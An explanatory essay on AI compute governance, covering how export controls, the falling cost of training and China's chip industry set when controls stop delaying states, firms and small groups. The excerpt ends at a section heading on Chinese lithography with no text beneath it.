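# Why the window from compute controls closes at different times for states, firms and small groups

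## What are compute controls, and when does their window close?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Analysts measure it in chips or floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute controls are export bans, licences, reporting rules, chip-tracking schemes and agreed limits that restrict who may have or use large amounts of it. In the best-known case, on 7 October 2022, the United States banned sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI and restricted exports of the machines that make such chips.

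Some defenders of compute controls expect them to work only temporarily. They want the controls to delay a dangerous ability for a few years, giving governments and companies time to build defences that make the controls unnecessary. The length of the delay depends on who is trying to get the ability. A large state can build a chip industry, a company can buy or rent chips, and a small group can wait until someone publishes or leaks a finished model.

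### Why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms

Anyone who has downloaded a dataset, or a paper that describes an algorithm, can easily copy it, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. The US government ran into this problem in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with chips. A chip is a physical object. Whoever holds it can shut others out by disconnecting it, and nobody else can use the capacity that one user is occupying. Thousands of chips together need a large building, cooling and a heavy power supply. Most such sites are easy to spot on satellite images, although an owner could bury one or hide it inside another industrial plant.

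Chips are also countable. The research group Epoch AI, in its *Data Insights*, estimated that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026. Because chips differ in performance, Epoch AI converts such totals into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated performance. The TPUs came to 2 million H100-equivalents.

Very few companies can make the best chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML built, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). These market shares are from 2020 to 2023. The barrier to new competitors changes more slowly, since ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A government that can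 persuade two or three companies to cooperate can apply controls to most of the world's supply.

The rules on compute change faster than the industry, so a window can close because a government changes its policy, even without technical progress. *Who Does Withholding Delay* (Commey, 2026) follows the American rules to the middle of 2026. In January of that year, the Commerce Department began reviewing exports of chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200 to eligible Chinese buyers case by case instead of presuming refusal. In May it confirmed that companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, still need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

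### Training, inference and weights

Developers train a model by passing a vast quantity of data through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that make up the model, until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes a great deal of compute at once. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, and finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

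Once training ends, the weights are a set of files, and whoever has a copy can run and alter the model. Running a model takes far less compute than training it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of these two models took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, which is about nine days on ten thousand chips or 240 years on one. The finished model runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. xAI's models show the same gap at a larger scale. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that the company used 200,000 H100s for Grok 3. Grok 2.5, which xAI trained and used in 2024, fits in about 500 gigabytes of files and needs eight GPUs, according to Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source*.

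Anyone may download the weights of open-weight models such as Grok 2.5 and gpt-oss. A recent addition is Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on 1 December for customers to run on their own hardware and adapt with their own data. But someone who downloads a model may not have enough chips to run it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights), and Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips to run it. Chips also limit how many copies an actor can run. Someone with eight GPUs can put questions to one copy of Grok 2.5, but a state that wants thousands of AI agents working in parallel still needs a data centre. Controls on chips therefore still have some effect after the weights become available, though mostly on actors who want to run very large models or many copies.

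### The bridge strategy

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) set out an early form of the bridge idea in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They argued that the biggest spenders will usually be the first to find a dangerous capability, and that others will reach it later as training gets cheaper. They called the interval a critical period, in which governments should learn from the leading developers what is coming and prepare for it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put more weight on the preparation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. A rule that restricts an absolute level of capability has to cover more and smaller actors every year, and could eventually cover individual citizens. They therefore urged governments to work on what happens after a capability spreads, much as climate policy funds flood defences as well as emissions cuts.

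Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested a size and duration for temporary compute controls in his essay *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025). The abbreviation stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. Critics had told him that strong AI might arrive before defences were ready. He replied that he would try legal liability first. If that proved too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut available compute by roughly 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment.

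Buterin's mechanism would put a trusted component in each industrial AI chip. The chip could keep running only if it received three signatures every week, one from each of three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would be the same for every device, so nobody could authorise one data centre without authorising all of them. Consumer hardware would be exempt. Unlike an export ban, which Buterin criticises for relying on trust in one's own side and distrust of the other, his scheme would reduce compute for all sides.

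Buterin calls both liability and the pause temporary stopgaps. He writes that a laptop will likely be able to do what a supercomputer could do five years earlier, and that the time gained should go into defences against hacking, engineered disease and manipulation. He offers the five years as a rule of thumb and gives no data for it. He also applies the same figure to everyone, although a state with its own supercomputer doesn't have to wait for laptops to catch up.

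### Two kinds of target

Whether compute controls can work depends on their aim. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes two kinds of target. A frontier target concerns who can build the most capable systems of the day and how fast those systems are advancing. A fixed-capability target concerns a set level of ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox in a garage, which a government wants to keep permanently from certain people. The compute needed to reach the frontier keeps rising, so regulators with a frontier target have a small number of huge data centres to watch, while the compute needed for any fixed ability keeps falling, so the number of people to watch grows every year.

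Toner, an AI policy researcher, explains the difficulty with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons. In it, technical progress keeps reducing both the amount of uranium a small bomb needs and the degree of enrichment required. At first, inspectors can guard the large stocks and the enrichment plants, but eventually they have to investigate anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls become more intrusive and less effective. Real nuclear technology has not developed this way, which is one reason controls on it have lasted.

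The same export ban can therefore make sense for one aim and be useless for another. Toner thinks chip controls can't stop someone from stacking eight GPUs in a basement, but are much more realistic as a way to limit how many actors can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. For misuse by small groups, she proposes treating the delay as an adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, in which society can prepare. Developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back open releases for a while. Better forecasting also lengthens it by letting preparation start sooner. She thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to do this.

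One objection to Toner's scheme is that perhaps only the frontier matters, if the best models can always defend against weaker ones. She thinks this may hold in some cases, and counts such defense as one use of the buffer. She also warns that the buffer may be too short, for instance if somebody finds a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking.

She estimates the interval from a world-class cluster to a high-end gaming chip in a laptop at "only a couple of years", less than half of Buterin's five. Neither figure is a measurement, and the two may not refer to the same event. A laptop can run a model that somebody else trained and published long before it could train one, so an estimate of the delay is of little use without knowing how the actor gets the capability.

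### Closing time

Closing time runs from when a capability first appears to when controls no longer keep it from a given class of actor. Anyone stating a closing time has to specify the actor, the capability and the route of access. The adaptation buffer doesn't specify an actor. It ends at "wide availability", when almost anyone can have the capability, and a rich state or company may have had it for years by then.

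Commey supplies the arithmetic, in a model of what happens when a laboratory withholds its weights. An actor may develop an equivalent model itself, steal the weights, train a copy on the answers of a hosted model (distillation), buy access through an intermediary, or wait for a foreign release. It gets the capability when the fastest route succeeds:

T = min(T₁, T₂, T₃, …)

If each route to a capability has a constant chance of success per year and the routes are independent, their rates add up, and the average wait is one divided by the sum. A hypothetical firm might need five years on average to train an equivalent model, while a public release would come after one year on average. The rates are then 0.2 and 1.0 per year, so the expected wait is 1/1.2 years, or ten months. If chip controls double the average training time to ten years, the sum falls to 1.1 and the wait rises to just under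 eleven months. The controls work as intended but delay the firm by less than a month. If nobody would release, steal or copy the capability, the same controls would delay the firm by the full five years.

The independence assumption makes the controls look slightly more effective than they are, because an actor that cannot buy chips has more reason to steal weights. The capability also has to be specified as carefully as the route. Commey points out that a model can be an adequate substitute for the task of finding flaws in software without being adequate for breaking into a network on its own. The window therefore closes at different times for these two abilities, even for the same actor.

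### Three classes of actor

Pilz and colleagues sorted actors by how much they spend on training. In their illustration, a large investor reaches "Capability X" first, a company with a moderate budget reaches it later, and an individual reaches it last. This order assumes that everyone trains their own models. If a model with the capability is released openly, the company and the individual can gain it on the same day, provided both have the chips to run it. Judging controls also requires knowing whether the law can reach an actor and whether that actor can make chips.

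Great powers, above all the United States and China, have public budgets and answer to no higher authority. Other states can bargain with them or refuse to supply them, but cannot fine them. Great powers can also pay for a chip industry. Sastry and colleagues record that the United States and the European Union each committed about $50 billion in subsidies, and that by 2023 China had produced a fairly advanced chip for Huawei's phones. But self-sufficiency is a matter of degree, since even American companies have depended on TSMC's factories and ASML's machines.

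Firms hold most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together own around a third of all AI compute, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI accounted for another 20 to 30% at the end of 2025. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports that the most expensive single training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Total budgets are far larger. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost just under $10 billion for the three months from July to September 2026. Spending on that scale can be traced, and a firm has an address, bank accounts and customers, so a regulator can refuse it a licence or order a cloud provider to cut it off. Some firms design their own chips, but they still need a manufacturer to make them.

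Small groups include terrorist cells, criminal gangs and circles of hobbyists. They have a few chips at most and cannot make their own. The law applies to them in theory, but the police have to find them first, and the American export rules of 2022 did not cover gaming chips. Compute controls affect small groups mainly indirectly, by limiting who can train the models they might later download or steal.

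Some actors do not fit neatly into the categories of state, firm or small group. Buterin expects any government that passes a safety rule to exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it, which would give those companies a state's legal protection. The American licence requirement deals with part of this problem by applying according to where a company is headquartered, so a foreign subsidiary is not exempt just because it is registered elsewhere. Proxies are harder to classify. If an intelligence service gives a gang stolen weights and data-centre time, the gang has a small group's budget, but the window closes for it when it closes for the state. Commey puts state agencies, organised criminals and well-funded competitors into a single class of sophisticated adversaries, because all of them can look for substitutes when a laboratory withholds a model. That class is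 too broad for chip controls, because only the state can build up a chip industry.

Small states are legally equal to great powers but mostly face the same supply problems as firms. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes countries whose attackers use frontier models but whose defenders can't get equivalent tools because of price, missing infrastructure or another government's export decision. Even countries that have access today can lose it if the supplying state revokes it. Compute controls may therefore delay these countries' defenders more than their attackers.

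## How does falling training cost reach actors at different times?

An actor that wants a model's capabilities has to train its own model unless somebody releases, sells or leaks a finished one. The wait depends on how much compute the training takes, how much the actor has, and how fast the requirement falls. A short formula gives the closing time from these quantities. The rate of decline is hard to pin down because published estimates range from a factor of under 2 to a factor of about 60 per year, and the true rate probably differs between actors.

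### From money to performance

Pilz and colleagues break training into two conversions. A developer spends i dollars and gets b operations, so b = f_h(i), where f_h is hardware price performance. Training turns the operations into a model with performance p, so p = f_a(b), where f_a is algorithmic efficiency. Together they give

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something a developer can measure directly, such as how accurately a language model predicts the next word. A capability is what the model can do in the world, such as writing working software. Performance improves smoothly as compute grows, but a capability may appear suddenly, so nobody can predict exactly how much compute a dangerous capability will require.

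Over time, a dollar buys more compute, and reaching a given level of performance takes less of it. The paper's figures are dated, but they show how the two rates combine. Between 2006 and 2021, the number of operations a dollar bought on AI chips doubled about every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute required to train a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of test images, halved every nine months, a factor of 2.5 a year. Together, these rates imply that the price of training such a classifier should fall by a factor of about 3.6 a year. The actual price fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of about 3.8 a year.

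### The access effect and the performance effect

A given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They call the second effect the performance effect: the same money buys more performance each year, so the biggest spender also reaches higher performance.

In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz describe a large investor, a company and an individual, none of whom raises their spending. As training costs fall, the access effect brings Capability X first to the large investor, then to the company, then to the individual. The performance effect also lets each of them train a more capable model on the same budget, so by the time the company has X, the large investor may already have a more dangerous Capability Y.

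The lead shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a laboratory with a thousand times more compute can't do noticeably better. Some ceilings are practical, as when a voice assistant only has to recognise a fixed list of commands and gains nothing from understanding rarer words. At the ceiling, the performance effect stops helping the leader while the access effect continues. Followers reach the same level one after another, no sooner than they otherwise would, but by then the leader has nothing better. Anyone relying on the leader's superior models for defence loses that advantage, although Pilz and colleagues note that a leader with more chips can still run more copies.

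The model assumes constant spending, but investment by AI companies rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest spenders, which widened their lead. When the target is the frontier, growth in spending matters more than efficiency. If leader and follower benefit from the same efficiency gains, those gains cancel out, and the follower can catch up only by adding compute faster than the leader. Shared gains do help the follower reach a fixed capability, because the compute required falls for everyone.

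### A formula for the wait

Suppose a capability first takes C operations to train, and that the requirement then falls by a factor g every year, the catch-up rate. An actor can put B operations into one training run. After t years the requirement is C/g^t. The actor can train the model once that figure has fallen to B, which happens when g^t = C/B. Taking logarithms gives the closing time:

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

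In this example, which uses invented compute budgets, a frontier laboratory first reaches a capability with 10^27 operations. A state under export controls can manage 3 × 10^26 (not an estimate of China's stock), a modest firm 10^25 and a small group 10^22.

| Actor | Compute (B) | g = 3 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State under export controls | 3 × 10^26 | 1.1 years | 0.4 years | 0.3 years |
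| Modest firm | 10^25 | 4.2 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| Small group | 10^22 | 10.5 years | 4.2 years | 2.8 years |

Changing g changes all the waits in the same proportion, so at any value of g the firm waits almost four times as long as the state, and the small group more than nine times as long. The order in which they arrive is therefore much more certain than the dates.

The formula also implies that a control that cuts an actor's compute by a factor of k lengthens its wait by ln(k)/ln(g) years. The delay is the same for rich and poor actors, provided that both were already short of the requirement. A tenfold cut adds about 2.1 years at g = 3, ten months at g = 16 and under seven months at g = 60.

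Better hardware shortens the waits because a fixed budget buys more operations each year. If B grows by a factor of h each year, gh replaces g in the formula. If chip price performance doubles every two years, the small group's wait at g = 3 falls from 10.5 years to about eight. Export controls limit both B and h, since they keep the newest chips from the buyer.

All three actors in the example already have enough compute to train some capable models. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, which took about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3. Specialised biological models of this kind could help someone design a weapon, and limits on large training runs would not delay their development.

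The window also starts to close on the day a capability appears, which may be well before anyone notices it. At g = 3, a state gets the capability after 1.1 years, so if a laboratory takes six months to discover what its model can do, almost half of that time has passed. At g = 16, the state would already have the capability by then.

### How fast does the requirement fall?

The standard estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024). According to EA Crux Project's *Algorithms (AI Capabilities)*, they used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a catch-up rate of 2.8 times a year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3.

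Several other estimates are close to this one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a figure of about 3× a year that researchers derived from the falling prices of open models.

The study by Ho and colleagues covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model in post-training, above all by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining loss, the error they make in predicting text, was roughly the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149. An estimate based on loss alone would show no progress between them. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the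 same pattern in GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart but differ little in pretraining.

Estimates that include post-training are higher. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) suggests progress of about 4.5 times a year, compared with somewhat below 3 for loss alone. According to gentic.news' *Beyond Better Models*, researchers at Epoch AI estimate roughly 10 times a year, with significant uncertainty. Epoch AI's guide, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, says that only a handful of people truly understand how much software progress matters.

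The highest figures come from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He set out to estimate the rate at which followers reproduce an existing capability. This can exceed the rate at which methods improve at the frontier, because followers know that the capability is possible and can train on the answers of stronger models.

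Scher used training-compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For a given score, say 30, he picked out each model that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. He then fitted a line through those models to estimate how quickly the minimum compute fell, and repeated this for scores at five-point intervals. On a weighted average of the slopes, which gave more weight to scores with better data, the minimum fell 57-fold a year, while the median was 16-fold.

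The individual slopes ranged from about 2 times a year at one level to almost 30,000 at another. Scher treated 16 to 60 as the result of this one method, and his overall estimate was 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. In the formula, that interval gives the small group a wait of about 2 to 17 years.

One commenter on the post thought the wide spread showed that the method was unreliable. The commenter suspected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 were inflating the rate, because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make the next models look like bigger advances than they were. Scher reran the analysis without the two models and got 44 for the weighted average and still 16 for the median, and the commenter withdrew the claim that they drove the result. The worry is still reasonable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after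 Grok 3 and reached the same band of scores with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, a difference too large to come from a week's progress in training methods.

The scores may also overstate progress if developers tuned newer models to the benchmarks or if test questions leaked into the training data. Many newer models also reason at length before answering, which moves part of the cost from training to inference. In Scher's own check, Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, used about an eleventh of the training compute of a Qwen model released seven and a half months earlier and outperformed it. But it wrote about seven times as much text to complete the index's tests, which by Scher's estimate cost about eleven times as much to run. The cost per task is still small, so this would hardly deter a small group, but an actor who wants to run thousands of copies would need more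 chips.

Even the critic agreed that a factor of 3 a year was too low for catch-up. The evidence fits a factor of around 10 or 20 better than 3 or 60, at least for companies that can learn from stronger models. A rate that includes training on other models' answers measures more than independent development, so adding distillation as a separate route would count it twice.

### The forecast for September 2026

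DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after a training run of about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 the smallest training run to produce a score of 65 would have taken around 1.9 × 10^23 operations, one twentieth as many. His 80% interval ran from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. The commenter who doubted his method made a similar prediction of 3 × 10^23.

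That month, the AI company Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that its undisclosed training recipe matches the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro (the version that has only been pretrained) with about one fiftieth of the operations, at a cost of around $0.5 million. The run took 1.6 × 10^23 operations, slightly fewer than Scher's central figure, but the result doesn't settle the forecast.

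But Magic compared base models by their loss, whereas Scher's forecast is about a finished model's score. After a short period of reinforcement learning, Magic's model solved 31% of a set of competition mathematics problems. The finished DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had presumably had far more reinforcement learning, solved 65%. Scher expected the makeup of the index to change, so testing his forecast would require a finished model's score on the same version of the index, as well as a reliable figure for that model's training compute.

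Magic's results also show that the saving depends on the subject. Magic's recipe saved a factor of 120 over DeepSeek V4 Pro on computer science papers, but only 21 on mathematics papers. Differences of this size are lost in a single g for "AI", so a government worried about one capability would need the rate for that capability.

### Small training runs gain less

The table applies one rate to all three actors, but some improvements work only in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model's weights for each piece of text, might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 at 10^25.

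Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed important innovations from small models and measured the loss in efficiency. These innovations accounted for a factor of less than 10, and the team's survey of the literature added another factor of less than 10. The total gain for small runs was therefore below 100, or at most about 1.5 times a year over the eleven years. The team's summary, *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the decade's pretraining gains to innovations whose benefits grow with compute. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* reports a similar gain of 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay the same.

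Better data raises the figure somewhat. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44, or 1.9 a year. At that rate, the small group in the example would wait about 18 years instead of 10.5, and at a factor of 1.5 a year it would wait about 28.

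These waits are rough estimates, because Patel and Han's experiments stopped at 10^19 operations, a thousandth of the small group's budget. They also suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones, which would partly offset the advantage that large runs get from better design. Even so, a small group that trains from scratch with public methods probably faces a lower g than a state does, which would make the gap between them wider than the table shows.

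### Gains that laboratories keep secret

Pilz and colleagues first assume that an efficiency gain benefits everyone at once, then drop the assumption. OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms when it released GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. New methods now spread through leaks, staff who change employers and researchers who discover them independently. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, and their internal teams probably get them earlier and more cheaply than outside customers do.

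If methods reach an actor d years late, the formula becomes t = d + ln(C/B)/ln(g). With g = 3 and a lag of one year, the state's wait in the example almost doubles, from 1.1 to 2.1 years, while the small group's rises from 10.5 to 11.5. Secrecy therefore causes the largest proportional delay for an actor that already has nearly enough compute. But the lag probably differs between actors. A state can recruit researchers, spy on laboratories and pay for its own experiments. A firm can do some of this, while a small group mostly has to wait for somebody to publish.

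Rediscovering a method also takes compute. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and argues that having less compute makes experiments harder to run. The formula leaves out the compute used for experiments, because B covers only the final training run. Chip controls can therefore slow an actor in two ways, by shrinking its final run and by delaying the research that would have made a smaller run sufficient.

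SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* says that secrecy rarely holds for long. It describes repeated cycles in which a frontier laboratory jumps ahead with a new approach, and rivals then identify the important advances, reverse-engineer them and close the gap. A lag measured just after a jump will therefore look longer than one measured at the end of a cycle.

Outsiders seldom see how large the private gains are. But on 22 November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, acknowledging that this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Anthropic's chief science officer responded with his own company's curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that laboratories rarely share such data.

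The evaluation organisation METR analysed OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper found that loss on a fixed sample of the company's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

That does not make g seven times larger. Loss falls when a company uses more compute or uses it better, and the catch-up rate includes only the second effect. gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep stretch is partly due to a backlog and may not last. Two broader indices of capability, ECI and MCI, also show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och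 kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for this mismatch, that models differ in how well they use longer answers.

The data do show that a leading company's private progress can depart sharply from its earlier trend without outsiders knowing until the company publishes. Magic's recipe is a smaller example. If it saves a factor of 48 over DeepSeek's, as Magic measured on private code, Magic is three and a half years ahead at g = 3, or 1.4 years ahead at g = 16. Magic says it turned to efficiency because it did not have 100,000 chips, so scarcity can also push a firm to find savings that better-supplied rivals lack.

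Even such a recipe would do little for the small group in the example. Magic tried it at 1.1 × 10^22 operations, which is about that group's whole budget and would cost roughly $35,000 at the price Magic reports for its larger run. The resulting base model predicted private code less accurately than DeepSeek V4 Flash, which anyone can download.

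## How long can controls hold back a state that makes its own chips?

In the formula for the wait, an actor's compute budget B is fixed, but a great power can raise B by building its own chip industry. China is the main example. How long export controls can hold it back depends on how fast its factories can replace the parts and machines it can't import, and on whether the governments imposing the controls have a fixed-capability target or a frontier target.

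### Lithography and memory

An AI chip combines a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that hold the data and feed it to the die. China's manufacturers can't print the die's circuits as finely as TSMC does, and its memory companies have only just begun to make HBM.

A lithography machine prints circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer. *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) describes the main types. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and immersion DUV machines add a thin layer of water that focuses the light more sharply. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, which prints much finer patterns. A factory that has only immersion DUV can still make fairly advanced chips through multipatterning,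 which exposes the same layer several times, but every extra exposure takes time and may be slightly misaligned. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the most advanced chipmaking needs both speed and precision, and that only EUV offers both.

None of ASML's EUV machines has reached China. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) recounts how the Netherlands blocked a sale in 2019 under American pressure. But China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and its leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, uses ASML's immersion machines to make its best chips. Epoch AI puts SMIC's densest process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects that gap to last until at least 2030.

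China can still make AI chips under lithography controls, but the controls make each chip weaker and more expensive. Blablová and Rahman (2025) reported in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that fewer than half of SMIC's chips at this level worked, compared with 90% of TSMC's.

Memory limits how many chips Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, can finish. Before American controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took effect around the start of 2025, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will have to rely on HBM that Chinese companies make or smugglers bring in.

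### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI uses Huawei as a stand-in for the Chinese industry. It estimated Huawei's production by working out how much memory the company could get from each source and how many chips it could complete with that memory.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
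| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The total of 1.5 million chips agrees with the *Wall Street Journal*'s report of Huawei's plans. The smuggling figures are much less certain. Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors and calls the result highly speculative.

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has roughly a seventh of the rated speed. Huawei's chips add up to 880,000 H100-equivalents, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips add up to 23 million. Huawei therefore produces less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of the uncertainty ranges.

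A comparison of whole countries would probably look worse for China. Epoch AI assumes Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that Chinese companies produce, so counting the others would add little. On the American side, the TPUs that Broadcom shipped for Google in the third quarter of 2026 alone came to more than twice Huawei's output for the year.

Rated speed also overstates the performance of Huawei's chips, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's and leaves more of each chip idle. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but even with help from Huawei's engineers, it couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia's chips.

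### From a shortage of memory to a shortage of performance

Epoch AI also calculated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It used SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, will devote 30,000 silicon wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It assumed that Huawei would get 75% of CXMT's HBM at first and 65% by 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. On these assumptions, Huawei would make around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 and Nvidia nearly 100 million. Huawei's share would stay at around 1% or less throughout.

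The reason for the gap changes between 2026 and 2028. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei would have from Chinese suppliers, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte, so its total compute output is about 200 times Huawei's. By 2028, Nvidia has only 11 times as much memory, but its chips provide 9 times as much compute per gigabyte, so its output is still about 100 times Huawei's. At that point, more memory would help Huawei less than better chips would. Even if smugglers brought in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers provided in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, Huawei would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

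The increase appears to have started slowly. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, a fairly recent generation. By late October, CXMT was planning to begin production even though only 20 to 30% of its output worked (Hess, 2026, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*). Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found at the end of November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet, although Huawei was shipping HBM without naming the supplier. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may therefore be too high for 2026. Because the supplier is unnamed, it is also hard to check how much of the memory is Chinese and how much is smuggled.

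Huawei's main plan for better chips is to stack logic dies on top of each other, a method it calls LogicFolding. This would pack in more transistors without finer lithography, but defects make it difficult. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI dies would work, and about 1% of two-die stacks. Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips in 2028, on a denser process.

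In a 2030 scenario from Epoch AI that is optimistic for China, the country's HBM production grows eighteenfold from the end of 2026. Huawei then makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, or 12 to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. If Huawei's output doubled every year after 2030 and Nvidia's stayed at its 2028 level, Huawei would catch up in about 2033. Nvidia's output will almost certainly keep growing, so Huawei is very unlikely to match it before then while the controls last.

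### When could China make its own lithography machines?

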